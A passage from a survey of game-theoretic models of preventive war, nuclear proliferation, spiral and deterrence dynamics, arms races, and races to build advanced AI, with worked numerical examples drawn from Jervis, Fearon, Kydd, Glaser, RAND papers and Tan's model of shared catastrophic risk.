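*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, adds patchy intelligence. The builder has to master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then making a working bomb. In each round the rival may learn which stage the builder has reached, or may learn nothing. If it learns that the builder is still in the first stage, it can wait. If the second stage is dangerous enough to justify war, the rival attacks as soon as it finds the builder there, and it may also attack after enough rounds without learning anything.

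Silence is hard to interpret because the builder has had more time to advance, but the lack of a bomb test suggests that it has not got far. Suppose that it has a 30 per cent chance per round of mastering the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of mastering the second. After one round, there is a 70 per cent chance that it is still in the first stage, a 27 per cent chance that it is in the second, and a 3 per cent chance that it has mastered both. The rival would know if the builder had mastered both, so after a silent round it should put the chance of the second stage at 27/97, or 28 per cent. This rises to 60 per cent after three silent rounds and 94 per cent after ten. But if the second stage is easier, with a 50 per cent chance per round, the estimate never rises above 43 per cent, because a builder that had reached the second stage would probably have finished by now.

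A war that the rival starts after a long period without news may prove mistaken, because the target's programme is still in its first stage and the rival could have waited. This is a milder mistake than in Debs and Monteiro's game, since the target does have a programme. Suspicion can also build into a crisis and then fade. Coe thinks this fits Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors reported that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary. Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria look more like responses to definite news.

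Better intelligence makes mistaken wars rarer, but Bas and Coe find that it usually makes war more likely overall, because the rival catches more builders in the second stage. If intelligence is very poor and the rival is impatient, an improvement can make war less likely. The rival is then more likely to hear that the programme is still primitive and wait, which gives the builder more time to succeed. Outside help that greatly speeds up the programme usually makes the builder less likely to get the weapon, because the rival attacks much sooner.

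The historical record weakly supports the prediction about timing. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's test on 219 cases. Rivals attacked in about 6 per cent of cases where they estimated that the weapons programme was less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent where success was further off. They were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. These rates imply no more than about 13 attacks, so a few cases either way would change the comparison. Even when success seemed near, rivals did not attack in about 94 per cent of cases, so the model explains when a rival would attack better than whether it would.

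### What a threatened builder does

A state building a new weapon can stop, hide the programme, find a protector, or try to finish before its rival can act. Hiding the programme makes discovery less likely, a protector increases the harm the rival can expect if it attacks, and working faster shortens the time in which an attack is possible.

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, divides states' strategies for seeking nuclear weapons into hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. A hedger develops some of the technology but stops short of a weapon. In his later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang uses a series of questions to predict which strategy a state will choose, as Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A state that faces no acute threat will hedge at most, as Argentina and Brazil have done. So will a threatened state with a formal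 guarantee from a great power, such as Japan, and one whose politicians cannot agree on whether they want a bomb, such as Sweden during the Cold War. A threatened state that has no guarantee and whose politicians agree that they want a bomb will try to build one. It will sprint if it is too strong for others to stop. If it is vulnerable, it will look for a major power willing to shelter the programme, and hide if it can't find one.

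Switzer's (2024) review of the book *Seeking the Bomb* reports that ten states tried to hide their nuclear weapons programmes and only South Africa succeeded. This suggests that outsiders find most secret programmes in time to act, often through pressure rather than force. But deterrence has limits, since ten governments thought the odds good enough to try.

Sheltered pursuit has worked better. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb while a major power that could have stopped them chose not to. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and China preferred a nuclear North Korea to the alternatives. A protector can also remove the reason to seek the bomb. Monteiro's *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* summarises a later article in which he and Debs argue that states want nuclear weapons only when they face a grave threat and no ally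 offers reliable protection against it. Switzer likewise says that belief in the protector matters more than a signed treaty, which is a weakness in Narang's second question. He also points out that Narang has no general theory of how politicians come to agree on building a bomb. That makes the scheme more useful for sorting past cases than for predicting new ones.

Hedging looks like the safest choice, and it can also bring rewards. Japanese leaders have hinted at going nuclear when they doubted American protection, and the United States has responded by renewing its promises. Coe's model suggests that some states start a weapons programme as much to win concessions for giving it up as to have the weapon. This can prevent an early agreement, because the state expects better terms once it has made progress. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that the mere ability to build a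 bomb can make a state more secure, but warns that it can also cause instability. A rival may not be able to tell a state that has stopped just short of a weapon from one that is about to finish.

A weaker state can gain from building a weapon quickly if its rival is slow to attack. Coe estimates that after discovering a programme close to success, the United States would need at least a few months to mount a limited attack and about a year to invade. A state that could finish sooner would have little to fear from discovery. A weaker state also has reason to hurry if its rival cannot fight now but may be able to later. The Soviet Union was in this position after 1945, when Americans had just finished one huge war and had little desire to fight another. German planners before 1914 hoped to get through a similar period of danger while they built up their fleet.

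### Where the two views part

Fearon and Powell would agree with Debs and Monteiro that a builder cannot be trusted to behave well once it has the weapon. They disagree over whether a rival's threat to attack can replace the builder's promise. It can if the builder is free to give up the weapon, the rival can see whether it has done so, and there is time to attack if it has not.

Economic growth fails the first test, so a rival that fears the result faces the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Muskets had a similar effect in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. A Maori tribe could get them when a European ship happened to land nearby, and other tribes could neither predict nor prevent the landing. Bas and Coe argue that tribes with new muskets attacked their neighbours partly to stop them from getting muskets too.

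A large navy seems to pass all three tests, because shipyards are easy to see and a fleet takes decades to build. Kocher expected the United States to be able to deter China from building a navy that could operate around the world, but China has since built a very large navy. The United States could see the build-up and had plenty of time to respond, but a threat to attack a nuclear-armed country over its shipbuilding would not have been believable. Even a visible and slow programme will go ahead if attacking it would harm the rival more than the weapon would.

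Debs and Monteiro's argument applies best to nuclear programmes, because they are slow, governments choose to start them, and parts of them are easy to hide. A cyberweapon or a pathogen may need only a small laboratory and a few months of work, which leaves rivals little to see and little time to respond. The theory predicts more suspicion in such cases, but not always more war, because a rival that cannot find the laboratory would have to consider conquering the country instead of bombing the site.

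Civilian uses can also make war possible without secrecy. If a technology brings wealth as well as military power, a state that abandons it gives up a great deal, and may lose less from an attack that would delay the work by only a year or two. The state might then build openly, expecting an attack, and the two states could fight with nothing hidden. This may apply to advanced AI, although it is unclear how much outsiders could observe.

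## Whether arming frightens a rival or restrains it: the spiral and deterrence models

The models of Fearon, Powell, and Debs and Monteiro assume that each state knows what the other wants, but governments often have to guess. If a rival is building a new weapon out of fear, building one in reply will make it more afraid, but if it wants the weapon to take something, holding back will make that easier. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out these two views, now known as the spiral model and the deterrence model, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

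### Two opposite mistakes

In both models, conflict grows because a government misjudges how its rival will react. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, summarises the two mistakes. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. The rival wanted little more than security, but now it is frightened or angry and more willing to use force. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, so two states with only minor differences can end up at war.

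In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand, and war requires a mistake on each side. The government makes a concession, wrongly expecting it to satisfy the rival, but the rival decides that its threats worked and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival mistakes this for a bluff and may push on until a war starts.

A policy that works against one kind of rival does harm against the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives British policy in the 1930s as an example. Many in Britain believed that skilful diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and were inclined to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but with Hitler in power it "helped destroy Europe".

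According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, someone who holds the deterrence model has to believe that the rival is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. They also have to believe that the rival knows the defender has no designs on it, and so has no reason to fear the defender's weapons. Finally, they have to believe that the rival sees concessions as weakness and expects a state that gives way on one issue to give way on others. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which leaves these points largely open. One can think that the threat of retaliation often prevents attacks without thinking that every rival fits this description.

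The handout also suggests when each policy is safer. Firmness works best against a state that has large aims and knows it, because such a state will take any concession as a sign of weakness. Conciliation may be safer with aggressive states that do not see themselves as aggressive, such as Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, since the strong one is more likely to think that its threats won the concession. Conceding anything that adds to the rival's power is also risky, as with Stalin and the Finnish islands. Several of these tests require knowledge of the rival's thinking, which the government lacks. It can more easily judge the rival's strength and the military value of what the rival is asking for.

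In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes spirals that begin when governments wrongly believe that other states usually give in to threats, or misunderstand what a rival cares about. In 1950, for example, American leaders did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces away from the Yalu River, on its border with North Korea. A state can also start a spiral without making a mistake, by building weapons that it knows will alarm a neighbour because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera prefers to call this a security dilemma and to reserve "spiral model" for conflicts that involve a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use the two terms for the same thing, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

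### The stag hunt

States find it much harder than householders do to protect themselves without threatening others. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open before 1914 could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. This is the security dilemma, and Jervis explains it with a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

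Two states that can each deploy a new technology before they understand it well may face the same choice. Suppose each gets 4 if both wait and 2 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it gets 3 and the state that waited gets 0. Let q be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 4q, and deploying is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Waiting is better only if q is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 per cent sure its rival will wait should therefore deploy, even though both states would prefer that neither did.

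Jervis found similar reasoning in a 1903 British army memo about railways that Britain and Russia might build towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both countries built one, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, so the memo recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

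If deploying alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state then does better by deploying whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival waits and 2 instead of 0 if the rival deploys. Both states deploy and get 2, though they could have had 4 if both had waited. Trust can solve the problem in the stag hunt, where a state that is sure its rival will wait does better to wait too, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where that state still does better to deploy. States that expect to play the game many times may still cooperate, but there may be only one round if the first to deploy gains a lasting lead.

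The spiral and deterrence models therefore differ in the rival's payoff from deploying alone. That payoff is 3 in the spiral model, where the rival acts out of fear, and 5 in the deterrence model, where the rival has reason to deploy even without fear.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes the game of Chicken if both states deploying is worth −1 instead of 2, making it the worst outcome. Each state would most like to deploy alone, but if its rival deploys, it would rather wait. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will deploy regardless. Jervis points out that many familiar deterrence tactics, such as making commitments that are hard to back out of, serve this purpose.

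Jervis thinks the fear of waiting alone while a rival arms drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If waiting alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, a state would wait as long as it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. A state that can survive a nasty surprise can wait to see what its rival does first. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

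Fear on one side can be enough to make both deploy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky divide states into normal ones, which have the payoffs of a stag hunt, and bad ones, which always take the hostile action. With the payoffs above, if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B is bad, A will deploy even if it expects every normal state to wait. If B knows that A thinks this, B will deploy too, even if it is sure that A is normal.

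Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find that even a small chance of meeting a state that always arms can make an arms race certain. Suppose that 5 per cent of states always arm. Another 10 per cent are so nervous that they arm if they see more than a 4 per cent chance that their rival will. A further 20 per cent arm if the chance is above 14 per cent, and the rest arm if it is above a third. The first 5 per cent are enough to make the most nervous states arm, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 15 per cent. The next group then arms, raising the chance to 35 per cent, and so the rest arm too, even though 95 per cent of the states would have preferred that nobody arm.

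### Offence, defence and technologies nobody understands yet

How much a weapon alarms others also depends on what it can do. Jervis distinguishes four cases, based on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states may be able to feel safe together |
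| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

When defending is easier than attacking, an arms race tends to slow down. If a state can offset ten new enemy units with five of its own, and its rival can offset those five with two or three, both soon stop building. When attacking is easier, each state has to match or exceed its rival's build-up, and in a crisis each may also gain by striking first. If offensive and defensive arms look different, a state that wants only security can buy defensive arms without alarming anyone. A state that plans an attack has to buy offensive arms, and its neighbours can see this and prepare.

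Jervis thinks that most periods of history were closest to the top right case, with defence stronger but hard to tell from offence. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left case. Its leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that whoever moved first would win, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argues that if these leaders had understood the weapons they already had, Europe would have been in the safest of the four cases.

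Nuclear weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Defence against them is impossible, but attack makes no sense either if both sides have a secure second strike. Jervis therefore treats the situation as equivalent to one where defence has the advantage. A system to protect cities from missiles sounds defensive, but it threatens the other side because the state that has it could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines threaten the other side's deterrent much less, since they are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines.

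A poorly understood new technology will probably seem to fall into the most dangerous case. Leaders have never fought with it and must guess whether it favours the attacker. Leaders guessed wrong about more familiar weapons before both world wars, and a cautious government will assume the worst about a rival's version. It may also be unable to tell what the rival's work is for, since the same research on a pathogen can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that any weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this goes too far, because a fortress cannot be used to invade another country, but few new technologies have such a clear purpose.

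Learning more about a weapon does not always reduce the danger of war. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Jervis argues that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Once they did understand it, they had a reason to replace those weapons with less vulnerable ones. Jervis's scheme leaves out accidents. A technology that is useless for conquest would count as stable, but it could still harm everyone if it failed.

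### Fear without bias

Jervis blames much of the security dilemma on leaders who do not see that they frighten others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any country feeling threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". He assumed the Soviet Union knew the alliance was harmless, so Soviet objections could only be a sign of bad intentions. A leader who thinks like this will see every frightened reaction as further proof of hostility.

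The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in 1997 that fear can also grow between leaders who reason well. In his account of the spiral model, a state does not know whether its rival seeks only security or wants to expand, and it learns from what the rival does. Suppose a state is 70 per cent sure that its rival seeks only security, and that security seekers arm half the time while expansionists always arm. The chance of seeing the rival arm is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and security seekers account for 0.35 of this. If the rival arms, the state should lower the chance that the rival seeks only security from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. This inference is sound because expansionists are more likely to arm.

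Suppose the state must now decide whether to deploy the technology in the stag hunt, where security seekers will wait and expansionists will not. Waiting is the better choice if the probability that the rival is a security seeker is above two-thirds. The state would therefore have waited at its earlier estimate of 0.7, but at 0.54 it deploys. The rival may also be a security seeker, and it will now draw the same conclusion about the state. If the rival keeps arming, and a security seeker would arm half the time in each round, the state's estimate falls to 0.37 after the second round and 0.23 after the third.

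How far the state's trust falls when its rival arms depends on how likely it thinks a peaceful rival would be to arm. If the state realises that its own weapons are frightening, and that a peaceful rival in this position would arm nine times out of ten, its trust falls only to 0.68 and it still waits. If it thinks like Acheson and believes that a peaceful rival would arm only one time in ten, its trust drops to 0.19. A spiral can start without this bias, but the bias can make it much worse. A rival can also raise trust by not arming, which in this example only a security seeker would do.

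Kydd found that tragic spirals, in which two security seekers end up in conflict, are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially when states have good information. One expansionist is enough to cause a conflict, but two security seekers will clash only if they fail to recognise each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true of states that deal with each other for many years. Such states may misread each other's actions and may not know when the other has misread theirs. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan was consistent with existing policy, but China saw it as a serious escalation. A state that does not know its rival has misread its last move will think the rival's response is unprovoked, and may retaliate. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated model, a single misreading can lead to a long or even permanent conflict, and conflict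 between peaceful states can remain common even when misreadings are very rare.

These results come from models, and past arms races are a better guide to how common spirals are. But the reply suggests that a government should worry about how its rival saw the government's last move, as well as what the rival wants.

### How an arms race might prevent a war

In *Arms races and arms control*, Kydd (2000) later formalised the opposite view, the deterrence model. He notes that game theorists had paid it less attention than the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his model, arms races happen when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one of them is unsure how much military spending the other can bear. The states arm and then bargain again before either decides whether to attack.

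A simplified example shows how this could keep the peace. A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A can afford a large army, it would win a war with probability 0.7 and will accept no less than 0.6 of the territory. If it cannot, it would win with probability 0.4 and will accept as little as 0.3. B thinks the two cases are equally likely. If B offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A is weak and gets a war worth 0.2 when A is strong, for an average of 0.45. B therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war half the time.

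If A can build up its army first, B can see what A can afford. B then offers 0.6 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, and there is no war. The army is expensive, but a treaty limiting it would have left B unsure of A's strength. Kydd concludes that arms control is hard to achieve during a dispute with this kind of uncertainty, and that an arms race may even make war less likely. Races and wars could still tend to occur together, because both are more common when tension is high.

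The argument depends on B being able to see A's build-up and judge from it who would win. B can do this much more easily with a row of new battleships than with a secret research programme whose outcome is uncertain. It also helps that B is unsure only of A's strength. If B were also unsure of A's aims, the build-up that showed A's strength might convince B that A was planning a conquest.

### Rivals that are both insecure and greedy

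The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. He thinks the most important case that neither model covers is a rival that is both greedy and insecure.

In the stag hunt example, a greedy rival is one that would get 5 from deploying alone. A firm policy might reduce this to 3 by preventing the rival from gaining from its lead. But this only turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. The rival will still deploy if it thinks the other side is less than two-thirds likely to wait, so it needs reassurance as well. Threats that frighten it further could make matters worse, because insecure states are less willing to compromise, take a harder line in crises and have more reason for preventive attack.

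A state whose rival might be both greedy and insecure does best to find forces that can defeat an attack without threatening one. Glaser notes that a state can adopt a purely defensive strategy on its own, without a treaty, and that such a strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy. He does not rule out offensive weapons, which in some circumstances do not make the rival less secure. Much the same policy suits a government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. This policy is harder to follow when the technology is new, because the government may not know which of the technology's uses are defensive.

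Glaser also doubts that a state learns about its rival as a single person would. A change in one state's military policy can alter who has influence inside its rival. Some scholars hoped, for example, that arms control talks would give civilians a larger role in Soviet defence policy. A government may also exaggerate the danger it faces because it evaluates its own policies poorly.

Glaser's distinction between greed and insecurity matters for how historians judge the two models. He points out that those who argue that Germany deliberately started the First World War refute the spiral model only if they can also show that Germany wanted the war for reasons other than insecurity.

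### Arming when motives are known

States may also arm heavily when they know exactly what their rivals want. In Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two states decide in each round whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. Weapons last from one round to the next, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender. If weapons are cheap enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each then has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1).

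Suppose an attacker needs m times as many weapons as the defender. If m is 3, each state builds one weapon and stops, because a second would give it an advantage of only two to one. If m is 1.5, each builds 3, and if m is 1.1, each builds 11. As m approaches 1, the number each builds grows without limit. Secrecy also lengthens the race. If m is 1.5 and a state could add two weapons before its rival noticed, each would need 5 to be safe instead of 3. In a second version of the model, the states may fight at the outset if a build-up would cost so much that they prefer an even chance of victory. Eisenhower had a similar worry about the cost of permanent readiness.

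Fearon also considers a security seeker that faces a greedy state. Suppose that arming costs each of them 1. If only the greedy state arms, it gains 4 and the security seeker loses 10. If the security seeker always armed, the greedy state would never arm, and the security seeker would be wasting its money. In equilibrium the security seeker arms with probability 0.75 and the greedy state with probability 0.1, so the greedy state catches its rival unprepared only 2.5 per cent of the time. In Fearon's version, which has many rounds, the security seeker also tends to arm more, and war does not seem very likely.

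Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, similarly finds that, in a model where states choose their arms at the same time, a state tends to arm more if its rival comes to value territory more. He compares this with David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", with strong armed forces but little interest in taking territory.

It would therefore often be wrong to assume that the more heavily armed state is the aggressor. In the updating example, arms were a sign of an expansionist because expansionists armed whatever they expected their rival to do, but Fearon's greedy state arms only if it has some chance of using the weapons. So a greedy state that expects strong resistance may look peaceful until its rival disarms, as someone who holds the deterrence model would predict.

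### How fear and commitment problems combine

A spiral of this kind depends on doubt about motives. If two states in the stag hunt were certain that each would wait as long as the other did, both could wait. The commitment problems that Fearon and Powell describe can arise without such doubt. A state can end a spiral by proving that its aims are peaceful, but this proof is less useful against a commitment problem because aims can change. Jervis notes that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to remain so, which is one of the difficulties that states face and Rousseau's hunters do not.

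The two problems can also combine. In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state expected 5.6 from fighting at once. When its rival's chance of winning was going to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, waiting was worth up to 6.4, so the declining state had no reason to attack. This assumed that the rival would bargain once it was stronger. But the rival might instead be an expansionist that will attack in the second round whatever the declining state offers. Against an expansionist, waiting is worth at most 4.6, which is less than the declining state expects from fighting at once.

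If the declining state is 70 per cent sure that the rival will bargain, waiting is worth up to 5.86 on average, which is better than fighting. If it then sees the rival arm and its confidence falls to 54 per cent, waiting is worth at most 5.57, so it attacks. Neither the shift in power nor the doubt would have caused this war alone. Without the shift, waiting would have been worth up to 6.04 even if the state were certain that the rival was expansionist.

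In a later article, Jervis warned that leaders deep in a conflict may come to see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the destruction. A rising state that does not arm during its window of vulnerability remains easy to attack, but if it arms to protect itself, it can bring its rival closer to that conclusion.

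## Why a state might deploy a dangerous technology early

Deploying a powerful new weapon closes its builder's window of vulnerability and, if a rival is building one too, settles the race. Some threatened states hide their programmes, while others rush to finish, usually by testing less. How much extra risk a state should accept by rushing depends mostly on what it thinks its rival will do.

### An illustration

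Suppose a state can deploy a new technology now or work on it for another year. Deploying first without an accident is worth 1, and coming second to a rival that avoids an accident is worth 0.2. An accident by either side leaves both with 0. The chance of an accident is 0.3 now, and another year's work would reduce it to 0.1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the state deploys now, it expects 0.7. If it waits and its rival holds off too, it can go first a year later and expects 0.9, so with no rival it would certainly wait. But the rival may deploy during the year, at the same 0.3 risk. The state then has a 0.7 chance of getting 0.2, which is worth 0.14. If q is the chance that the rival goes first, waiting is worth 0.9(1 − q) + 0.14q, or

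0.9 − 0.76q.

This falls below 0.7 when q is above about 0.26. A state that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold off should therefore deploy now, even though doing so triples the risk of an accident.

The state has more reason to wait if losing the race is less harmful. If second place is worth 0.6, the state should deploy early only once q passes about 0.42. A state that expects little from more testing has less reason to wait. If a year's work would only reduce the accident risk to 0.2, the state should deploy once q passes about 0.15.

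The danger of attack can lead a state to deploy early even when its rival is unlikely to deploy. With q at 0.1, waiting is worth 0.824, compared with 0.7 for deploying at once. But suppose an attack on the programme during the year would leave the state with 0.3. If the chance of an attack is above about 24 per cent, the state does better to deploy at once. A threat meant to stop the technology would then bring it into use sooner and in a more dangerous form. This assumes that deployment ends the danger of attack, as it might with a weapon that protects its owner from the first day.

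The same threat of attack can delay deployment if deploying is what triggers the attack. Suppose q is 0.4, so the state would normally deploy now, but a rival threatens to attack if it deploys before finishing the year of safety work. The state will then wait if the chance of attack is above 26 per cent. But if the rival would be just as likely to attack a careful deployment a year later, waiting would not reduce the risk of attack, and the state would still deploy now, however high that risk was. The rival therefore has to be able to tell whether the state has done the safety work, which may be harder than seeing whether the technology is in use.

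### Evenly matched rivals

The illustration favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a state whose rival holds off is certain to go first a year later. Suppose instead that each state has an even chance of coming first if both deploy at the same time. First and second place are worth 0.6 on average, so each state expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if both wait and 0.42 if both deploy now. If only one deploys now, it expects 0.7 and the other expects 0.14. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better to deploy now whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both waited.

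If second place is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, each state gets 0.72 when both wait, slightly more than it would get by deploying alone. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state will wait if it is confident enough that the other will.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two possibilities in a model written for RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

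A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and brings the cost c on itself as well as its rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise the countries can both keep to the baseline, provided that each expects the other to.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 2. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both keep to the baseline. Both accelerate, and each gets 5. If c is 3, a country gets only 5 by accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to start. They may still race if they distrust each other, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. Once its rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so holding back no longer makes it safer.

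Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace again each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if it sees the other do so. Suppose both paces earn the same income from AI until then. A country that accelerates first benefits only if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival responds. With c at 1, the threat keeps both countries at the baseline if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below a half, although they would race if they chose only once. The model keeps that chance constant. If it rose as the technology matured, restraint would be weakest as the systems became most dangerous.

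Root (2026), in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated choices. Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Repetition helps in the model of Abraham and colleagues because both countries would lose from a permanent race, but it may not help countries that expect a sudden breakthrough to end the game.

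### What the racers know about each other

Abraham and colleagues stress that a country must be able to see whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace, since it cannot punish acceleration it does not notice. They include Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's work among the studies in which changing what states know can help them cooperate.

Some information may make a race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early formal model in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. In that model, disaster becomes more likely if competitors know too much about one another's progress. One explanation is that a team that learns it is slightly behind knows that cutting one corner could put it in front, and a team that learns it is slightly ahead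 can expect its rival to do this. Teams that are unsure of their positions have less reason to think that taking a particular risk would decide the race.

The two arguments concern different kinds of information. Knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise to test its systems helps, but knowing exactly how close the rival is to success may not. In practice, an inspector who can check whether the promise is being kept will often also learn how close the rival is.

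### When the rival seems certain to go ahead

One might expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to frighten both sides into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, AGI is worth V if it works safely and costs I to deploy. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise each of the two states loses D. In the simplest case the first to deploy takes the whole prize. It can then expect

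πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other state can expect −(1 − π)D. The possible disaster reduces both sums by the same amount, so it drops out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D may be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that a state loses 10 by deploying a system, the system has a 0.8 chance of working safely, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. A state will go first if the system is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from deployment only if the system is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region." At a value of 25, a state expects to lose 10 by deploying, but it deploys because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival deployed instead. If each state would lose 200 in a disaster, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse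 disaster therefore widens the region without changing the decision to deploy.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to start one. In Tan's model, a state that declines to deploy AGI is still in danger, because its rival will deploy it and may lose control of it.

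The pressure is greater if each state thinks it is the more careful of the two. Suppose a state in the example puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. By going first, it lowers the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2. Since a disaster is a loss of 100, this reduction is worth 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment even if the system had no other value. Both states can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them is wrong. Tan mentions that the heads of several AI companies have justified their efforts in this way. A limited accident that convinced everyone of the danger could then speed up the race, since each state would be more anxious to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful.

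One of the two remedies Tan considers is a deposit. A regulator would require anyone deploying AGI to pay it beforehand and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. To align the deployer's decision with the two states' joint interests, the deposit would have to be twice D, or 200 in the example, for a system worth perhaps 25. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still discourage haste. Another difficulty is that no regulator has authority over two great powers.

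The winner could instead share the prize. In the example, the loser would need to receive 40 per cent of it. This would remove much of the fear of coming second, but the loser would have to trust the winner to share when it no longer needed to.

In Tan's account, a state that monitors its rival and sees that it is years from finishing has time to be careful, but if the state sees that the rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

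### The case that self-interest favours waiting

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from much the same fears but conclude that states should hold back. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions that usually motivate a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what else would follow if both were true.

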